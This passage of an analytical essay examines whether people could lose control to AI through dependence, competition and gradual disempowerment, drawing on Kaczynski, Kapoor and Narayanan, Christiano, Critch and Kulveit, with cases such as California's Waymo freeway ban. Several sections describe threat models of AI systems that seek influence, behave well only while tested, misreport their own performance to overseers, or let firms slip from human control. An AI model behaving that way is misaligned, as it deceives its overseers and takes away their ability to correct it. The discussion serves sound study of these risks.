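Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about giving up whole fields of research. He argued that doing so would deny treatment to millions of sick people and push the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on it. He also called it "economic suicide" for companies and nations. He preferred narrow prohibitions, such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A safer design would make each device fetch its copying instructions from a central server, which could withhold them.

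Kurzweil's best evidence was the computer virus, which had once seemed capable of destroying computer networks. He estimated that defences had kept the damage below 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of runaway copying but a poor one to the fear of dependence, because antivirus software protects people by making decisions they have no time to make themselves. And if giving up a technology is economic suicide, competition does push people towards machines they cannot abandon, as Kaczynski had claimed.

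The two also agreed that the good and bad parts of technology are deeply entangled, since modern medicine needs chemistry, computers and a rich industrial economy. Ellul had said much the same. But the good and bad parts can sometimes be separated, as when governments banned leaded petrol and drivers kept their cars.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they argued that he saw the technology clearly but missed the courts, governments, markets and protest movements around it. They noted that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but accidents, regulation and public opposition stopped the industry long before that. In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001),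 they added that experts in 1974 forecast 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

Their other main example looks weaker now. Consumers in 2000 were rejecting genetically modified food, and one supporter of the technology told a newspaper that it was dead. Farmers now grow modified varieties on more than 90% of American maize and soybean land, though the European Union still grows very little. So public opposition shaped the technology, but only in some places. That would be enough to preserve different ways of eating, but it might not be if the places that refused a technology fell behind in wealth or military power.

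Brown and Duguid also thought that warnings can turn out wrong because they prompt people to act. Thomas Malthus calculated that population could double every 25 years, growing 256-fold in two centuries, while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold, and food kept up. But Brown and Duguid attributed this to better farming and smaller families in towns, neither of which owed much to Malthus.

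Brown and Duguid's account of machines is now out of date. They wrote that software was inept at tasks calling for judgment or initiative, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts asked to rate the possibility of robots displacing humans on a scale from zero to five collectively gave it zero. Brown and Duguid drew some of their confidence from such limits, and that part of their case has weakened as AI has improved. Their argument about institutions doesn't rely on those limits, but it does assume that people can act on a warning. One safeguard they mention is that users can disconnect their computers or shut them down, but Kaczynski claimed that people would one day be too dependent on machines to do so.

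Moen criticizes Kaczynski's values, arguing that he counted the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski thought people without modern medicine could accept disease stoically, but did not suggest that office workers accept bureaucracy the same way. He also insisted that unless industrial society ended, people faced either extinction or a life like that in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where the state engineers everyone to be content. Moen finds no argument for limiting the future to those two outcomes, and the prediction seems inconsistent with Kaczynski's view that societies are unpredictable.

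These objections defeat Kaczynski's case against industrial society as a whole. They weaken the dependence argument less, because someone who is grateful for antibiotics and pianos could still accept it. It requires only the value judgment that people lose something important when they can no longer overrule the machines, even if the machines decide well.

### Governing what nobody can switch off

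Hendrycks later restated the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Kaczynski had assumed that society would become more complex; *Superintelligence Strategy* explains how AI itself could cause this. Once companies run by AI set the pace, their rivals need AI to keep up, and business becomes faster and more complicated, which leaves even more for AI to do. If one airline's software changes fares every few minutes, for example, other airlines can no longer set theirs by hand. Meanwhile, staff lose the skills they would need to take over again. Each choice seems sensible because it saves time or money, but eventually, halting the systems "would cut off the source of our livelihoods".

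Sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose that each of 100 public agencies can save £1 million by dismissing the staff who could run its services by hand. Each agency's dismissals add £2 million to the expected cost of a national breakdown, spread evenly over all the agencies. An agency that dismisses its staff saves £1 million and bears only £20,000 of the added cost, so every agency does it. Together they save £100 million and add £200 million to the expected cost of a breakdown. Nobody intends this kind of drift, but a legislature could stop it by requiring every agency to keep its backup staff, which would leave the country better off.

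Hendrycks and colleagues compare a civilization that depends on AI to one that depends on its power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows what is wrong with the last step of Kaczynski's argument, because people can still change a system that they can't switch off. Rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century, and their governments still decide who may own a power station, what it may burn and often what it may charge. They can also close individual stations while the rest of the grid keeps running, as Germany did with its nuclear reactors.

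Dependence is not new either. Moen remarks that Kaczynski worried about power plants failing but not about the rain failing, although farmers relied on rain just as much. A modern country has far more control over its electricity than a medieval village had over its weather. People can also govern systems that are too complex for anyone to control in detail. A central bank could not set every price in an economy, but it can change the interest rate and watch what happens to inflation.

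Machines that make decisions could be harder to replace than parts of the grid. A government can replace power stations one at a time because they all supply the same thing. It would have more trouble if hospitals, banks and food distributors all ran on one company's model, or on systems so interdependent that removing one stopped the rest.

Manual skills matter too. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. If AI had replaced both the controls and the engineers, the distributors would have had to wait for someone to repair the software.

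The most important difference between AI and electricity is that an AI system can advise the people who decide whether to keep using it. A regulator who wants to close a power station can consult meters, accounts and independent engineers. An AI system might write the reports on its own performance and estimate the cost of replacing itself, which brings back Good's worry about who advises the people in charge of the switch. Even if the system has no goal of staying in use, an error in its reports could mislead the overseers as badly as deliberate deception.

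Even severe dependence on a system may only delay switching it off. Suppose a fault in a government's automated benefits system costs £5 million a day, and nobody remembers how to run the system by hand. Switching the system off would cost £50 million a day for 30 days while staff learned, and £1 million a day afterwards. The first 30 days would cost £1.5 billion, compared with £150 million for leaving the fault alone. Each later day would save £4 million, so switching off would become cheaper overall after about 368 days. A minister with an election in six months might leave the system on. If the government had kept trained staff, switching off would have saved £4 million a day from the start.

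Switching the machines off would amount to suicide only if people could not survive until they were able to manage without them. That could be true of a food supply, where a month's interruption would be catastrophic, but it would be much less likely if countries kept stocks and trained people, or replaced the machines in stages. Dependence therefore leads to a handover under particular conditions, which governments can look for and often prevent.

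Military competition makes prevention harder. A country that closes a power station for safety reasons can buy electricity from its neighbours, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an army that removed its AI would be outmatched. They therefore think voluntary pauses would fail, and propose that rival states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. This threat is most believable while a project is still experimental. Once a data centre also runs hospitals and food distribution, rivals would struggle to justify attacking it because of the harm to people who depend on it, and its owners would struggle to switch it off for the same reason.

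## From 1990: how institutions slow or block the transfer of decisions

People become dependent on a machine only after they have let it decide, and organisations can take decades to let it, even when it works. The Stanford economist Paul David studied one such delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares computers with electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* recounts that Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but at the end of the century only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not supply half of that power until about 1920.

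### Why factories waited for the motor

A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Its owner stacked the floors around the engine, which drove the machines through belts that all ran at the same speed, according to an article on the history site HNN. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that early adopters of electric power often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them almost nothing. The gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the overhead shafts, build lighter factories on a single floor, and place the machines in the order the work required. David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

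The obstacles to adopting the electric motor were practical, not legal. An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to knock it down, and managers had to learn by trial and error how to run the new kind of plant. Both obstacles were temporary, and steam-driven shafts eventually almost disappeared from American factories. David's study is therefore good evidence that adoption can take forty years, but not that it can stop partway. The motor also did not take over anyone's judgment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that workers in the reorganised factories had more autonomy than before.

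### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. They separate four things that people often lump together:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns a method into a product that people can use.
- *Adoption* is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product.
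- *Diffusion* is the spread of its use through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation.

Laboratories can speed up invention without speeding up adoption. A model might read X-rays very well as soon as its developers finish it, but a hospital still has to buy a product that contains it, connect it to patient records, retrain staff and settle who pays if it misses a tumour.

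Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. The essay attributes this largely to the difficulty of testing a complex model under every condition it will be used in. One example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been picking up the doctors' own diagnoses. The example also slightly weakens the essay's argument, because hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before outside researchers showed how poorly it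 worked.

Safety also limits how quickly a system can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not test unsafe cars on busy roads. In offices, the obstacle is often knowledge that nobody has written down. Some organisations barely change at all. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) notes that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

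The guide also lists reasons why doctors will not simply let a chatbot treat their patients, including malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. These hold someone responsible for a bad decision, so a surgeon who blames the software can still lose a lawsuit.

Better technology would weaken most of these obstacles, but Kapoor and Narayanan describe an exception in another essay from 2025. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, and they write that "we shouldn't and we won't". A more capable machine would not remove that limit, because it comes from a view about what machines should be allowed to do.

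### Controlling AI as a job

During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much of the physical effort in manufacturing, and more of people's work became operating and minding the machines. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that a growing share of human work will similarly consist of controlling AI systems, which includes specifying what a system should do, monitoring it and catching its mistakes. They think companies will pay for this because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors.

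The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that nobody has explained why AI could not manage other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any job, including managing AIs, and train the next model on the recordings. This is a strong objection to the idea that control will always need human labour. Monitoring is a task like any other, and the experiments on automation bias found that people are often bad at it. But a person can keep authority without doing the monitoring. For example, a hospital's board can dismiss the head of surgery without examining patients itself. Whether people keep such authority over AI depends more on whether they have the right and the practical means to overrule it than on whether they are better at the work.

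The argument about slow adoption also applies only to people who have to go through an organisation to use AI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that attackers can skip this step. To counter attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on better defences, such as email filters and secure software.

### What changed in 2026

The two have become more concerned about recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, which Good had described in 1965. In their 2025 guide they argued that this would not lead to superintelligence, because redesigning a system cannot remove obstacles outside it. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct unless and until the trend broke, possibly through self-improvement. He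 still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November they were starting a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), reports that leading AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers had rejected the agents' papers. It also says that institutions are a source of stability but need "serious reforms". In this view, slowing change can provide time, but protecting existing arrangements for their own sake blocks progress. This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, because all three still expect the pace of change to depend mainly on people and organisations.

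### California's bar on driverless freeway rides

California recently took decisions about freeway driving back from Waymo's driverless cars. On November 5, 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there was no collision.

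The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The department had already seen Waymo try to correct the fault itself. In May the company paused freeway rides over the same problem, and its recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed them later in the year, and the incursions continued. To return, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter reports that the department has set no timetable.

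Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the order could lead to injuries among passengers who switch to human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of institutions hindering progress. But a low average crash rate across all roads does not show that a car is safe in a closed lane where people are working, and the department had evidence of a specific fault that earlier repairs had not fixed.

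California could act within a week because every driverless car needs its permission and withdrawing that permission caused little disruption. Passengers could still use city streets or travel with a human driver. If most commuters had sold their cars and relied on Waymo, the same order would have stranded them, and officials would have hesitated. The permit is a good safeguard while driverless cars are few, but it will protect people's ability to refuse them later only if people keep another way to travel.

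### The Hollywood writers' contract

Workers can also resist handing decisions to machines. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI as a writer. It also barred them from treating AI text as source material, a classification that might have let them pay a person less for "adapting" a machine's story. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require it. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. A separate clause set a minimum number of writers for most series, from three to six depending on the number of episodes.

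The writers won these terms because studios could not make new programmes without them. The same bargain would be harder to win if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. The contract lasted only three years, so the union had to bargain again in 2026. It bound only the companies that signed it, and its AI clauses covered only writing, so an executive could still let software choose which scripts to film.

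### Decisions reserved for a licensed person

A licensing law can last longer than a contract and covers everyone in a state. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to let only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Insurers can still use AI to help process requests for treatment, which may speed up approvals.

However, requiring a licensed person to approve a decision does not ensure that they consider it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims flagged by a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the report is right, licensed doctors signed every refusal but made hardly any of the decisions, which is a familiar weakness of laws that require people to oversee machines.

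States can also transfer reserved decisions to machines. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The system makes a medical decision rather than advising a doctor, though Utah can end this by withdrawing the waiver that allows the trial.

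Professionals have an interest in keeping such rules, which helps the rules survive but is also a reason to examine them. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI. Under a ban, a person who cannot afford a lawyer may get no advice, so the rule protects lawyers' authority but can make it harder for that person to use the courts.

### Outside auditors at six AI companies

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline comes from voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set.

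An auditor's power to refuse to approve a company's controls is much weaker than California's power over Waymo, because a refusal would matter only if the government, investors or customers acted on it. Companies also choose their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning about $52 million a year from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and by limiting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Similar rules for AI would make an auditor's refusal more credible, and a law against releasing a model without a clean audit would allow a refusal to block the release.

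### Wide use and limited delegation

These brakes would matter little if people had already handed most decisions to AI, but wide use of capable AI doesn't show that they have. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that "deployment is not diffusion", because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people who rarely use it for anything important. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That share has surely risen since, and an hour of use can mean anything from checking spelling to choosing whom to hire.

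*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic, provides the clearest evidence on delegation in 2026. It examined Anthropic's own coding tool and about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About half of the activity was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of the code.

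So, early in 2026, even the people who used agents most had mainly delegated work they could check or undo. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude classified the actions, and a person who is involved may just be clicking "approve". Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, that is 8,000 in every million.

Large organisations were cautious too. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 23% said it was expanding the use of AI agents anywhere. No more than 10% said it was doing so in any single function, such as marketing. These figures are more than a year old and agents have improved greatly since, so the survey is better evidence that there is a gap between using AI and delegating to it than of how large the gap is now.

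Driverless cars provide a check that does not depend on surveys, because nobody sits behind the wheel to approve each turn. *Fortune* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so people still drive on well over 99.9% of them. The machines' share is growing, but it is still this small more than two decades after serious development began.

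Counting formal decisions can still miss a change in who really decides. A hospital could report that doctors made every diagnosis even if a model strongly influenced most of those diagnoses. The 2025 guide cites a survey in which about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The guide treats this use as sensible, and it usually is, but faulty advice can mislead even doctors who are free to ignore it, as the experiment in Pakistan showed.

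### When institutions use AI themselves

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that institutions only delay the transfer. AI companies are already working to remove the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. OpenAI, for instance, sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses, and its engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers. Competition may also gradually weaken institutions' resistance.

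Regulators who can block the transfer of decisions to machines are also starting to use AI to decide when to block it. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help them review trial plans and summarise reports of side effects. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department is responsible for vehicle safety, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

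Neither agency has given up its authority by doing this. An official who reads a draft from Gemini can reject it, and an agency with better tools might catch faults it would otherwise miss. The risk is that the regulator and the companies it regulates could rely on the same few models and make the same mistakes. A model that misses a weakness in a car's software may miss it again when an official asks for a list of weaknesses. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping some staff who test products themselves and by using models from several developers.

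### Telling a delay from a lasting limit

No one can tell from the early figures whether institutions are delaying the transfer of decisions or limiting it. Suppose machines make 1% of decisions in some field, and the ratio of delegated decisions to those that could still be delegated grows by half each year. If every decision can be delegated, machines make about 7% of them after five years, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen. If law or custom permanently reserves 70% of decisions for people, the shares are 6%, 20% and 28%. Hardly anyone could tell the two cases apart in the fifth year. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, raises the related objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI will go on behaving like past technologies.

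It is more useful to ask what evidence would make an institution change its decision. California's motor vehicle department has told Waymo what it requires, so its ban should end once the cars reliably avoid construction zones. The department meant the ban to be temporary, which is reasonable. All rules that exist because a machine makes too many errors will come under pressure to be relaxed as those errors become rarer.

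Some rules reserve decisions for people for reasons unrelated to preventing errors. Opinion polls have used scientific sampling since the 1930s. A large enough survey would be much cheaper than a national election and might better reflect the views of the whole population, since many people do not vote. Yet no democracy uses surveys to choose its parliament, because voters want to make the decision themselves, not just have it predicted accurately. Politicians still watch polls closely, so a method can influence a decision without the formal authority to make it.

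A limit of this kind can last if it imposes little burden or binds every competitor. A country loses nothing to its rivals by counting votes, but an insurer that pays doctors to read every refusal properly has higher costs than one whose doctors take 1.2 seconds. California's rule for insurers will be tested when software judges medical necessity more accurately than doctors do. If legislators then let the software refuse treatment, they were only waiting for better software. If they still require a doctor, and pay for enough doctors to examine the cases, the limit will probably last.

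## From 2019: gradual loss of influence over economies, culture and states

A law that reserves a decision for doctors or voters protects people only while people can still pass and enforce laws. Since 2019, several AI researchers have argued that people could lose this ability slowly, without a machine rebelling or anyone deciding to give it up. They worry that companies and governments would stop depending on people, which differs from Kaczynski's worry that people would come to depend on machines.

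### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, who warned in 2026 of an AI takeover within three years, described slower ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

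Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crime, but eventually they would do it by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world.

Institutions did such things long before AI. In 2014 inspectors compared the crimes reported to police in England and Wales with those the police had recorded, and found that about 19% were missing, or more than 800,000 a year. Christiano thinks corrections like this will work for a while, but would fail once the systems became so complex that people needed other machines to correct them, and those machines also pursued something easy to measure. Such a failure is plausible if inspectors rely on the police force's own software, but less so if they can still telephone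 the victims.

The second route begins with AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because good scores get people to trust and use it. Testing it harder for good behaviour might only teach it to look better. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. But if developers improve their models gradually, a model might learn to do roughly what people want before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending.

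As long as people could still recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, influence-seeking systems would have a reason to stay useful. Once people could no longer recover, that reason would disappear, and a war or a cyberattack could set off failures that spread from one system to the next. People could also lose control quietly, as when generals give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

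### Firms that serve one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more of the blame on competition. In his story, companies buy software to assist their managers, and the managers find it can run the staff without them. Companies that decline to use the software fall behind. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than people can. Eventually, they can together make everything they need. Critch calls this network the "production web".

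At first people benefit. Goods are very cheap and the firms give departing workers generous retirement packages, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are working against human interests, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

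Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He thinks correcting a single company's AI would likewise have little effect, so people would need to reduce the competitive pressure.

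Competition explains why the firms automate but not why they stop serving their owners. A firm whose AI really pursued its shareholders' interests could automate just as fully and trade in the same network, but it would have reason to protect the water its shareholders drink. Critch's story therefore also needs the assumption, which he makes briefly, that training gives the firms opaque goals that only roughly resemble what anyone intended. This assumption is close to Christiano's first problem. Without it, the likelier danger is that the firms serve their owners well and everyone else badly.

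### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its user asked. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way *explicitly*, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and *implicitly*, because these systems run on human work and thought.
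3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and this could be permanent.

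In a city's bus service, for example, residents have explicit control because they elect the council that runs it. Drivers have implicit control because the council has to offer wages and conditions good enough for them to turn up, whoever wins the election. If the city buys driverless buses, the drivers lose this control, although residents can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control does much to keep societies tolerable, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

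History suggests that being needed is not enough to protect people. Planters in the American South needed the labour of enslaved people but could deny them almost every right, because force stopped enslaved people from withholding that labour. People may also sometimes be protected without being needed. Few British pensioners work, yet governments have raised the state pension in nearly every year since 2011 by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners are not a clean test, however, since the workers who pay for those pensions expect to draw one themselves. The theory is most convincing as a claim about people's ability to withhold something that powerful organisations cannot get elsewhere.

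### How influence could drain away

In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and most of them get their money by working. If wages collapsed, as some economic models predict, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. Kulveit and colleagues describe two pressures that speed up the replacement of workers. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for workers but not for software. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and another reason to automate.

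If the money went to the owners of AI instead, the economy would still serve human wishes, though those of far fewer people. For machines to displace the owners too, AI systems would have to control the spending themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this might happen, because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for owners to oversee, and some systems might in effect own themselves. They don't support this step well enough. Knight Capital's trading program ran without effective oversight for 45 minutes in 2012, but the money it lost still belonged to the firm's shareholders.

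In culture, the protection is that ideas have needed people to spread them. The Shakers, an American religious community that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. An idea that harmed its followers far more than celibacy does would also tend to run out of followers, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make an unrelated Meta model behave like Sydney. Developers now usually train their public models not to do this, so people could still get rid of a pattern they disliked, at least when it was this conspicuous.

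States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the forces sent to stop them did not fire. Automated forces would have hesitated only if someone had designed them to.

The effect on taxes is easier to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

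maximum labour tax = s / (1 + e × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and e measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If e is 0.5 and workers earn 60% of all income, the government can raise at most 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of output. If workers earn 10%, it can raise at most about 9.5%. It would then need other income, most obviously from the companies that own the machines.

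### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy government tried to repair a failing economy by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they would similarly be giving it more power over what they read.

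Money also buys influence over politics and opinion, as tobacco companies showed for decades. But doctors, courts, campaigners and governments worked against the industry and eventually cut smoking among American adults from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% recently. Links between institutions can therefore correct a problem as well as spread it, though this correction took half a century and millions of people died in the meantime.

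The process could stop at *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their share of influence, or continue to *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer while AI systems direct more and more of the spending | AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
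| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI chooses or makes most of what people see | Machines produce culture mainly for one another, and people cannot follow it |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and write the laws | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

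People can get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grew a hundredfold while their share fell from 100% to 5%, they would have five times as much as before and could buy more of anything that machines make in abundance. But they would feel the loss first in whatever they have to compete for or decide together, because whoever controlled the other 95% could outspend them 19 to 1 in an auction for land or a campaign to change the law.

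Estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2024, Critch wrote that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that led to extinction, a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is. It also lists the objection that advanced AI could help people solve the problem. People would still need to keep enough influence to act on that help.

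### What happened in states that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states* as governments that already depend little on their citizens' work. These states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore most other people.

Research partly supports the comparison. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for representation, that oil revenue pays for repression, and that wealth from oil does not bring the education and jobs that help people organise.

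Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s, and that the harmful effect appeared after that. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

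Norway is the best-known exception. It found large oil reserves in 1969, more than fifty years after all adults had won the vote. The government puts its petroleum income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norway remains one of the most democratic countries, but its people also pay high taxes and mostly work outside the oil industry, so the government still needs them. Botswana had been independent for only a year when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, yet it has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the governing party lost and gave up power peacefully.

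Qatar may be closer to the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Foreigners, whom the government can send home, make up more than 90% of the workforce, and citizens are rich but have little say in government. Qataris elected most of a national advisory council in 2021, then voted in a 2024 referendum to end those elections. Because Qatar had never been a democracy, it is stronger evidence that comfortable citizens may not gain political power than that they would lose power they already had.

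Even oil states depend on some of their people. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's production by more than half within weeks, which helped to bring down the shah. A government whose oil fields, power stations and police ran on AI might have no workers whose strike could threaten it. The comparison with oil states may therefore understate the danger of relying on AI, although the exceptions among those states suggest that the loss of democracy is not automatic.

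### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a more personal loss of agency in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in any of three ways:

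- *Reality distortion* means that the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that government agents are following them.
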